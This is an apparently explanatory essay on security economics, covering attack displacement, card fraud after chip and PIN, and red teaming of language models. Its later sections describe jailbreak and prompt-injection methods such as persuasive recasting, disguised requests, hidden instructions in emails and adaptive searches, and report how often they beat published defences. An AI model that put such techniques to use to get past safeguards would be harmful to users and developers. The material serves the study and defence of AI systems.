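They compared this rule with the best fixed defence, which a defender with complete knowledge of the system chooses at the start and never changes. Over *T* attacks on a system with *n* routes, the attacker's average profit under the learning rule exceeds his average profit against the fixed defence by at most

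*B*√(ln *n* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *n* + *u*)/*T*

where *B* is the defender's budget and *u* is the average of 1/*w* over the routes. With 25 routes of surface 1, the limit is 17% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.3% after 10,000. It applies to any sequence of attacks, including one by an attacker who sees how she has divided the budget.

When a defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, learning from his attacks can work better than fixing the defence in advance. Suppose ten databases look equally exposed but only one holds anything he can sell. A defender who can't tell which one would split her budget evenly, giving the attacker ten times the return he would get if she spent it all on the valuable one. If she learns from his attacks, she soon moves most of her budget to that database.

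The guarantee holds only on average over the long run, and many organisations could not survive 100 serious attacks. The first attack on any new route also meets no defence. Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move her budget without penalty, and that she sees how each attack happened. These conditions fit a security team that can switch between projects better than they fit a flood wall or a bank vault.

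Their bound also applies to the attacker's profit, not the damage he does. The defender benefits only if he stops attacking her because his profits are low. Barth and colleagues expect that he might then take up lawful work or attack another organisation. If he attacks another organisation, someone else bears the loss, so the value of her defence to society depends on how often attackers switch targets rather than give up.

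### Card fraud after chip and PIN

British banks provided a large test when they introduced chip and PIN in 2004. Customers began to approve purchases with a secret number instead of a signature. The blog post *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* explains that the PIN stops thieves from using stolen cards. The new cards also carried a chip that was harder to copy than the old magnetic stripe, which made counterfeit cards harder to pass off.

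The yearly losses, in millions of pounds, come from APACS, the banks' payments association, via Electronic Payments International.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 |
| Card not present | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 |

Fraud on lost or stolen cards fell by more than half and was still below half its 2004 level in 2012. Losses at British cash machines rose 81% to £74.6 million in 2004, according to The Register (2005), but had fallen to £35 million in 2007, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*.

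Counterfeit fraud fell by a quarter in the first year and then rose well above its old level. Criminals still copied British cards but now used the copies at foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* states that fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years. This is strong evidence of displacement, because the criminals committed the same kind of fraud with the same kind of stolen information and changed only the place.

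The figures for "card not present" fraud, which covers purchases by internet, phone or post, are harder to interpret. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reports that this fraud rose by £20 million between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2005, while all other card fraud fell by £54 million. Even if the whole rise was fraud displaced from other types, it offset only 38p of every pound of that fall.

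By 2008, card-not-present fraud was £178 million above its 2004 level, much more than the fall in fraud on lost or stolen cards. But APACS attributed part of the increase to the growth of online shopping. IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports a 243% rise from 2001 to 2008, which implies growth of about 16% a year before 2004 and 21% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, losses would have reached about £276 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. On this rough calculation, displacement explains about £52 million of the £178 million. Nobody knows how this fraud would have grown without chip and PIN, so the true figure could be quite different.

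Böhme and Moore report that the banks correctly predicted the fall in fraud on lost and stolen cards within Britain but badly underestimated how much card-not-present fraud would rise. The banks misjudged how quickly criminals could switch from one kind of fraud to the other.

Total card fraud rose from £504 million in 2004 to £609.9 million in 2008. Spending on cards grew faster, so losses fell from 14p to 12p for every £100 spent. Total fraud then dropped to £440.3 million in 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*, and card-not-present fraud fell by 19% that year. The criminals evidently did not make up everything they lost. But the official totals leave out losses that customers bore themselves, and the post on the 2012 figures describes growing numbers of complaints since 2008 from victims whose banks refused a refund.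 The real improvement may have been smaller.

### Hijackers, embassies and burglars

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and William Landes later found that there were far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. They used *vector autoregression*, which means they predicted the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind. They also tested whether the number of attacks of each kind shifted when each of six policies began.

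Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complex attacks such as kidnappings, which would mean the detectors did not reduce the total number of complex attacks.

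Individual cases fit the same pattern. In 2003, an al Qaeda cell in Turkey gave up a plan to attack the well-defended American embassy and chose the British consulate instead, according to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland.

Protecting one target can also protect others. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors in airports also reduced incidents involving diplomats. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, note that criminologists have long found displacement far from inevitable. Crime often falls near the protected place too, an effect called *diffusion of benefits*. A burglar who knows that some houses in a street have new alarms, but not which ones, may avoid the whole street. If the alarms prevent 100 burglaries, the net reduction is 70 if they cause 30 more in the next street, and 120 if they prevent 20 there.

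Terrorists may be more persistent than burglars, but the evidence is weak. Governments protected airports and embassies while much else was changing, and researchers have no comparable world without those protections. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) looked for dates when the average number of attacks on each of four types of target changed abruptly. As authorities became better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers, terrorists turned to businesses and private citizens. But Brandt and Sandler also attribute part of the change to state sponsorship, the rise of fundamentalist groups and a growing desire for carnage, so the shift doesn't measure the effect of protection alone. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings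 and may displace attacks.

Protection may even attract some attackers. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, note that a group might want the prestige of striking a heavily guarded site. Most models, including their own, leave this motive out.

### When repair lowers total risk

Counting attacks isn't enough, because the new attacks may do more or less harm than the old ones. Suppose a repair stops *N* attacks that would each have caused a loss of *L*. If a share *s* of them moves to another target, where each causes a loss of *L′*, the repair saves

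*N*(*L* − *sL′*)

If every attack moves, *s* is 1 and the repair helps only if the new attacks are less harmful. In an account published by the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of fortified buildings may have carried out fewer recorded attacks but done more harm to people. In card fraud, a pound stolen online does about as much harm as a pound stolen in a shop, so a repair brings a clear gain if only some of the fraud moves. The repair must still be worth its price. Mathews and Lowenberg cite an estimate that the surge in counter-terrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 brought only five to eight cents of benefit for each dollar.

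The share of attacks that move depends largely on what the next route costs. Suppose one of 100 criminals would gain £1,000 from an attack, another £2,000, and so on up to £100,000. If the cheapest route costs £10,000 to use, 90 of them would profit from it. If defenders close that route and the next costs £12,000, only two of the 90 stop and the other 88 move. If the next costs £40,000, 30 stop and 60 move.

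In Böhme and Moore's example, a single attacker can switch to the next route for only $1,000 more. When the firm knows the attacker's costs exactly, the first ten defences therefore save it nothing, and the eleventh saves it $25,000 a round. A firm that stops before the eleventh has paid for defences and still suffers every attack. In the port and station example, by contrast, each extra hour of patrol reduced the attacker's best payoff.

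Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, used the same example to study repairs made before a product goes on sale. They assumed that design reviews and tests remove the easiest flaws, which widens the gap in attack cost between each remaining threat and the next. With eight reviews and 24 tests, that gap grows from $1,000 to about $3,600. Only three threats then cost the attacker less than $25,000, so the firm needs three defences after release instead of eleven.

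Early repairs are also cheaper. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite a survey in which fixing a software error during operation cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it while developers were still setting the requirements. They chose their formula for the rising cost of attack because its shape was plausible and did not estimate it from data. They also assumed that developers fix every flaw they find and that every fix works, which they acknowledge is often untrue.

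Repair is also more useful when there are few flaws to find. Suppose a defender repairs ten flaws, and an attacker independently finds one at random from the original set. The chance that the defender has already repaired that flaw is 50% if there were originally 20 flaws, but only 0.1% if there were 10,000. In practice, both sides probably find the easy flaws first, which makes their discoveries more likely to overlap.

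At least some software seems to have a long-lasting supply of flaws. Barth and colleagues cite a 2005 article by E. Rescorla for the claim that people discover vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate. If repairs were using up a small stock of flaws, discoveries should slow down. A steady rate therefore suggests a large stock, but it could also come from a shrinking one if more people were searching or if updates kept adding new flaws.

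Even a large supply of flaws can shrink quickly if one repair removes many at once. Suppose a website has 200 forms that pass visitors' text to a database, and each could let an attacker insert commands. Correcting one form leaves 199 openings. But if every form reaches the database through the same piece of code, a programmer can close all 200 by making that code treat all text as data. A developer who retrains an AI model on a red team's findings likewise needs to know whether the change removed a whole class of failures or only the examples in the training data.

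Chip and PIN was a repair of this broader kind. A terminal that checked the chip could reject cards with a copied magnetic stripe, so banks didn't have to identify each forgery. But British cards kept the stripe so that they would work abroad, and criminals could still use forged copies in any foreign machine that relied on it. British banks urged other countries to upgrade because the benefit of the repair depended on how many adopted it.

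## Red teaming as a stand-in for the attacker

A red team can find some of a company's weaknesses before criminals do, usually for less than a real attack would cost. In game-theoretic terms, the team is looking for the attacker's best response to the current defence, which it has to estimate from the attacks it has the time and skill to try.

### What a success and a failure prove

Suppose attack *a* would gain the attacker *u*(*a*) on average after his costs. If he can choose any attack in a set *A*, his best response gains him

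max *u*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*

The red team tries a smaller set, *S*, and the best attack it finds is worth

max *u*(*a*), over all *a* in *S*

As long as the attacker could also carry out everything in *S*, the red team's result is a lower bound on what the best attacker could gain. More searching can raise this bound but can't lower it. If the team finds nothing, the bound is zero, which the company already knew because an attacker can always choose not to attack.

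A single attack proves that a weakness exists, provided the attack really worked. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, against three of Anthropic's AI models. A program flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of five other AI models then reviewed them. At least four of the five judges agreed with between 15.5% and 93.8% of the flags, depending on the target and the type of attack. A real success may also be out of an attacker's reach, because a team with the company's source code and a month of computing time can find attacks that no criminal would pay to find.

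When a red team fails to break a system, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the team is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures it by comparing how often the team would break a weak system and a strong one. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. It fails against 10% of the weak systems and 90% of the strong ones, so a failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. A fixed list of requests provides much less evidence per request. If a weak system breaks on one request in 1,000 and a strong system on one in 2,000, the tester needs about 4,400 requests without a break to shift the odds by the same factor. If a team breaks 90% of both kinds of system, its failure provides no evidence about which kind it tested.

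If *n* independent tries all fail, the chance of success per try is probably below about 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would have given the team a 95% chance of at least one success. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a defence for *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An automated attacker failed in all 300 tries against it, and the paper gives 1.3% as the upper limit on the attacker's success rate. But the attacker tried only five variants of the attack, 60 times each. If a variant that fails once nearly always fails, this is closer to five independent failures, and up to 45% of similar variants could still succeed. A better argument for this defence is that it ignores the wording of the notes the attacker plants, so rewording them can't help.

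### Effort, skill, access and breadth

The bound rises with the number of attempts. In an experiment from *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers tried to make versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini violate the priority order of their instructions, and refined their attacks as they went.

| System | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
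| Version trained to resist | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained version with a monitor on its output | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

A developer could quote either 0.4% or 11.7% for the trained version. The second figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, and it would probably have been higher if the workers had kept going.

A red team's results also depend on its skill and access. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The humans came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so greater effort may explain part of the difference. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden check. The automated search beat that defence 76% of the time without knowing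 about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it. A company that withholds such knowledge from its red team is assuming that no attacker will obtain it.

A team can also look in too few places. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. Single-attempt attacks that recast the request persuasively succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 7.63% of requests overall but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. A team that left out this subcategory would have missed the worst result. It also could not have relied on tests of an earlier model to decide where to look, because Opus 4.8's weak points included technical requests, such as writing software exploits, which both Fable models resisted almost completely.

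### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Many developers measure safety by running a fixed list of harmful requests or known attacks and reporting the average success rate. As in the earlier example of 100 request types, this average describes only an attacker who picks from the list at random. A real attacker can also write new attacks.

Suppose a tester runs 520 harmful requests and gets one harmful answer. This is reassuring if the tester wants to know whether the system fails on 1% of such requests or 0.5%. The tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, and by Kaur's formula a single failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly seven. But the same result also shows that an attacker can get a harmful answer.

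Franco's results show how much the type of attack matters. The table's first row covers fixed disguises, such as putting a request into code, and its last row covers an automated search that adapts to the model's answers.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

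The rows count attempts differently. Each of six disguises counts as a separate attempt on a request, while a whole adaptive search counts as one. Counting by request instead would raise the first row to only 1.0% and 0.2%, even if every successful disguise had worked on a different request. The columns aren't fully comparable either, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates depend on similarly mismatched comparisons.

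The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied protected against jailbreaks or *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. They used three automated attackers, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search, as well as the human competitors. Against two defences that add instructions to the model's input, a fixed test succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

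Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, allowed large amounts of computing, and let the automated attacker see the filters' confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken and left measuring the resources needed to later work, so their results don't show how many criminals would find these attacks worthwhile. But the original tests proved to be a poor guide to how the defences would hold up against a determined attacker.

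Later tests have given mixed results. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* also reports that, with one target model, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 133 of 300 tries both with and without an existing defence called SENTINEL. By contrast, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that works outside the model, succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is encouraging, but the adaptive result comes from one hand-written attack template. Since an attacker can always go back to the standard attack, 4.2% is still the better lower bound on the attacker's success rate.

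*CoDeL* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an adaptive attack beat Meta-SecAlign 18.9% of the time. Attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign have thus been 2%, 18.9% and 96% on tests derived from one benchmark. The set-ups may differ in more than the attack used, but if a real attacker could use all three attacks, the defender should plan for 96%.

### Red teaming as training

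A developer can train a model on a red team's successful attacks, then have the team attack the new version. Nasr and colleagues warn that training on a fixed collection of attacks rarely protects against new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, the training that made models robust included a search for new attacks as the model changed, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

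Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as a zero-sum game. The attacker sends a request *x*, the defender gives an answer *y*, and a judge gives the pair a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. Unsafe answers score −1, and safe ones score zero or more. The objective is

min (over attackers) max (over defenders) E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

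where E is the average over the requests and answers that the two players produce. In the formula, the defender responds to the attacker's strategy, while a real attacker responds to a finished model. The order makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game when both sides can mix freely, but it may matter for neural networks, which can't play every possible strategy.

The Self-RedTeam system uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn high rewards. One language model acts as both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. A second model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

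The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains by refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses if it does the reverse. The harmless requests are included because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. On both measures, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original intent of the request, and both players earn one for using the right format.

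Across four models that already had standard safety training, self-play improved nine safety measures by an average of 33% to 45%. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the largest model's failure rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training against fixed attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but with self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. As the defender learns to resist a tactic, that tactic earns less reward, so the attacker has a reason to try others. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) proposes several causes for the loss of variety, including the reward itself. If the successful attacks are less varied than all the attacks tried, rewarding success will make the next attacks less varied too.

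Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because anything bad for the defender counts as a win and the attacker can succeed by making it produce gibberish. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker instead has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one by offering safe information on a related subject. The defender earns its reward for complying with harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones. Gibberish helps neither player, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

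AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender because Paulus and colleagues think a model trained to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one instead of giving each a score. A rewritten request that changes the original meaning always loses to one that preserves it.

The table gives the attack success rates that Paulus and colleagues measured for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR, TAP and GCG are existing adaptive attacks.

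| Version | Fixed attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame did best on every test except GCG, an attack that uses the model's internal workings and writes unreadable text. Paulus and colleagues had trained only against readable attacks. A developer who quoted the 4.7% from the fixed attacks would still understate what each adaptive attacker achieved.

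The extra safety also made some models less useful. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious before AdvGame training, but only 69.9% afterward.

An attacker that kept improving was only part of the reason for AdvGame's results. When the attacker didn't improve, the failure rate on another set of fixed attacks was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full system. When the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them, the rate was 30.8%.

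The two papers also differ on how well Self-RedTeam works. Liu and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded against their version of Qwen2.5-7B 18.5% of the time, while Paulus and colleagues report 37.2% for a version that Liu and colleagues supplied. The untrained model also did worse in the second paper, where PAIR succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% in the first, so differences in testing procedure probably explain much of the gap.

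### A theorem that every answer is safe

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible request, including those the attacker never sends. If some request got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the score to −1. The attacker must do at least that well at equilibrium, so the score would be −1. But the defender could score at least zero by refusing every request. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so the players could not have been at an equilibrium.

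The proof depends on an attacker who can send anything, but the attacker in training can only rewrite each request it receives as a single message, and it loses reward if it changes the request's intent. The theorem therefore covers at best the requests that such an attacker could write. The game doesn't include attacks spread over several messages. One such attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three Qwen models after training, down from 76% to 88% before.

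In the theorem, an answer is "safe" if the judge scores it zero or higher. If the judge makes mistakes, the attacker can look for harmful answers that the judge accepts, and these don't count as failures under the theorem. Even good judges disagree. The five on Franco's panel reviewed the same 6,840 attempts and called between 20.0% and 66.5% of them harmful. But Liu and colleagues found that their trained models also did better under judges not used in training, so the gains don't come only from fooling one judge.

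The defender is also less free to refuse everything than the proof assumes. To keep the model useful, Self-RedTeam penalises refusals of harmless requests, and in an appendix Liu and colleagues treat this penalty as a rule against such refusals. Always refusing would break that rule, so the proof needs another permitted defender that is safe on every request. That defender would have to recognise every harmful request, however well disguised, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

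The proof also assumes that the answer to each request is fixed, but a language model's answers vary. Suppose a safe and useful answer to some request scores 0.5 and an unsafe one scores −1. If the defender gives the safe answer three times in four and the unsafe one otherwise, the average score is 0.125. An attacker who can hold the score to zero with another request has no reason to send this one, so a 25% failure rate can remain at equilibrium. But a real attacker who wanted the unsafe answer to this particular request would ask again.

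The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Players who keep adapting to each other can cycle indefinitely. If the warehouse guard always moves to the door the thief last tried, and the thief always tries the door the guard has just left, neither settles on the right odds for choosing each door. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps. PAIR sends single messages, so its attacks resemble the game much more closely than X-Teaming's do, and they still succeeded against the trained models 11% to 19% of the time.

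AdvGame reduces instability by generating its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. When it used only the latest versions instead, the failure rate on the second set of fixed attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium in its idealised form. But the game penalises each model for moving away from its starting point, so any unsafe answer the original model could give remains possible, though perhaps very unlikely.

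### Instructions that steer the search

A human or automated red team usually works from written instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories.

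To see how much this matters, they rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried each attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The success rates come from the 20,812 attempts that gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
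|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied with the model and the type of harm. Against the largest model, instructions that mentioned physical harm only in general terms succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named a specific physical harm succeeded 5.3% of the time, because the precise wording triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best overall.

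Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.31 for changing the model under test. A low success rate may therefore reflect the red teamers' instructions as much as the model. An exercise limited to physical harm provides no evidence that the model is safe from psychological manipulation, which an attacker is free to try.

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence for those effects is fairly direct. They didn't vary length, examples and definitions independently. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so some other feature of those originals could explain the differences. All the attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently.

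### Testing the model and missing the software

Some of the exercises in the review tested a model through a chat window, while others tested a complete system with access to software tools. Results can vary widely with the system tested. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacks on an undefended AI agent succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application, 19% in a banking application and never in an office application, so a team that tested only the office application would have found no successful attacks.

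Testing the model alone can also make a system look worse than it is. In the experiment with remote workers, adding a monitor to the trained model cut the share of broken tasks from 11.7% to 7.1%. The company should therefore test the whole system, including its filters and every route into it.

Suppose a company tests its customer service assistant through the chat window, and one harmful request in 1,000 gets through. The assistant also reads customers' emails, where one hidden instruction in ten works. The company can truthfully report a failure rate of 0.1% from its chat tests, but an attacker will use email because an attack is more likely to work there.

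### Dividing a fixed budget

A red team can't try everything, so it has to decide when to leave one area and open another. An area might be one type of harmful request by one route, such as fraud instructions in an uploaded document. Suppose a share *q* of the areas contain a weakness, and each try in a weak area succeeds with probability *p*. Opening a new area takes as much work as *s* tries, because the team first has to learn how it works. If the budget is worth *T* tries and the team makes *m* tries in each area, it can cover *T*/(*m* + *s*) areas. By the repeated-attempt formula, it then finds on average

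*T*/(*m* + *s*) × *q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ]

weaknesses. The table shows the result for 100 areas when *q* is 10%, *p* is 5%, *s* is 10 and the budget is 1,000.

| Tries in each area | Areas covered | Chance of exposing a weak area | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 67 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 17 | 37 | 58% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 17 | 92% | 1.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 99% | 1.0 |

With one try in each area, the team spends most of its budget on getting started. With 90, it learns almost everything about ten areas and nothing about the others. It should stay in an area as long as the next try adds more than the area's average return so far, counting the work of opening it. In symbols, it should make another try while

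*p*(1 − *p*)ᵐ > [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ] / (*m* + *s*)

Here that means 17 tries. The team doesn't need to know *q*, the share of weak areas, to decide how long to stay in one. It should stay longer if areas are harder to open or weaknesses are harder to trigger. The best number rises to 41 if opening an area takes as much work as 100 tries, and to 42 if *p* is only 1%. If opening an area takes no work, the team should try every area once before trying any of them twice.

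In practice, areas usually differ, so the team should start where a weakness is most likely and would do the most damage. Franco found that most successful adaptive attacks needed only one or two rounds of refinement, which favours testing many areas briefly. But his searches were short, so they could easily have missed weaknesses that take longer to find.

The same comparison applies after the team has found a weakness. Suppose each new weakness it finds saves the company £100,000. If searching new areas finds 2.2 weaknesses per 1,000 tries, each try is worth about £220. Another 50 tries on the known weakness might have a 20% chance of showing that the planned repair is too narrow, which would also save £100,000. Those tries are worth £400 each, so the team should make them first. If 50 more after that had only a 5% chance, they would be worth £100 each, and the team should search new areas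 instead.

Even the best plan in the table finds about two of the ten weak areas. If the company repairs both, an attacker with the same budget and plan still has about an 82% chance of finding at least one of the others. With three times the budget, the team could make 20 tries in each of the 100 areas and expect to find six or seven of the ten. The attacker's chance would then fall only to about 54%, because he needs to find just one weakness the team missed.

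## When publishing a weakness helps the attacker: the models

If a red team publishes a weakness it has found, the people who can repair it learn about it, but so does the attacker. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends mainly on how likely it is to lead to a repair and how much the attacker already knew.

### How likely a repair has to be

Suppose a building has two ways in. Attempts on one route succeed 80% of the time, and attempts on the other succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who can't tell them apart picks at random and succeeds 50% of the time. If someone reveals which route is weaker, the attacker takes it and succeeds 80% of the time, unless the owner repairs it first and lowers its success rate to 20%.

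Let *q* be the probability that disclosure brings a repair in time. The attacker's chance of success after disclosure is then

0.8 − 0.6*q*

If the owner would otherwise do nothing, disclosure has to bring this below 0.5, so *q* has to be above 1/2. But some owners make repairs without any publicity. If silence would bring a repair with probability *g*, the ignorant attacker succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.3*g*, and disclosure pays only if

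*q* > (1 + *g*)/2

An owner who would have repaired the weakness 40% of the time without disclosure must therefore repair it more than 70% of the time after disclosure.

If the attacker already knows which route is weak, silence protects nothing, and any increase in the chance of repair is enough. Between these extremes, if he knows the weak route with probability *k*, the threshold is

*q* > [(1 − *k*) + *g*(1 + *k*)]/2

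The table shows how likely a repair has to be after disclosure for disclosure to pay.

| Chance the attacker already knows | Silence never brings a repair | Silence brings one 20% of the time | Silence brings one 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 24% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The threshold is higher when the weak point is harder to find. If the building had ten routes, only one of them weak, an attacker who didn't know which route was weak would succeed 26% of the time. If the owner would otherwise do nothing, disclosure would have to lead to a repair more than 90% of the time to reduce the attacker's chance of success.

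The finder can also tell only the owner. The attacker stays ignorant, so a private report is better than silence whenever it makes a repair more likely. The same formula shows when publication is better than a private report, with the private report's chance of repair in place of *g*. If a private report leads to a repair 60% of the time, publication has to lead to a repair more than 80% of the time. The finder can also report privately first and publish later. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) describes how ABC News sent undercover graduate students to test security at nuclear research reactors on 25 university campuses. The network told the universities and the government its findings six weeks before the broadcast, which gave them time to tighten security and a good reason to do so.

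Disclosure can help even without a repair if it lets people protect themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Different View of Homeland Security Information* reports testimony by Stephen Flynn, a former Coast Guard officer, who argued that civilians are usually the first to respond to an attack. He noted that alert passengers with no security clearances stopped the only hijacked plane that failed to reach its target on 11 September 2001. In the two-route example, disclosure without any repair would be justified if the warning cut the damage from a successful attack by more than three eighths.

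### Repairs that give away the flaw

A defender may reveal a weakness by protecting it, even if she says nothing about it. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied this as a *signalling game*, in which one player can infer what only the other knows from what she visibly does. The defender knows how vulnerable a site is. The attacker doesn't, but he sees how she divides her resources before he chooses where to strike. If she spends more on a vulnerable site, an attack there does less damage, but he may also infer from the spending that the site is worth attacking.

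Powell found that secrecy generally matters more when an extra pound spent on a vulnerable site reduces the risk there by no more than it would at a safer one. The defender then *pools*, which means she divides her resources the same way however vulnerable the site is.

The two-route building shows why. Suppose guarding a route full-time lowers the attacker's chance of success there by 20 percentage points, and guarding it half the time lowers it by 10. The attacker can see the guard but doesn't know which route is weak. If the owner always guards the weak route, the guard's presence reveals the weakness, so the attacker takes that route and succeeds 60% of the time. If the guard divides his time equally, the chance of success is 70% on the weak route and 10% on the other. The attacker can't tell which is which, so he picks at random and succeeds 40% of the time.

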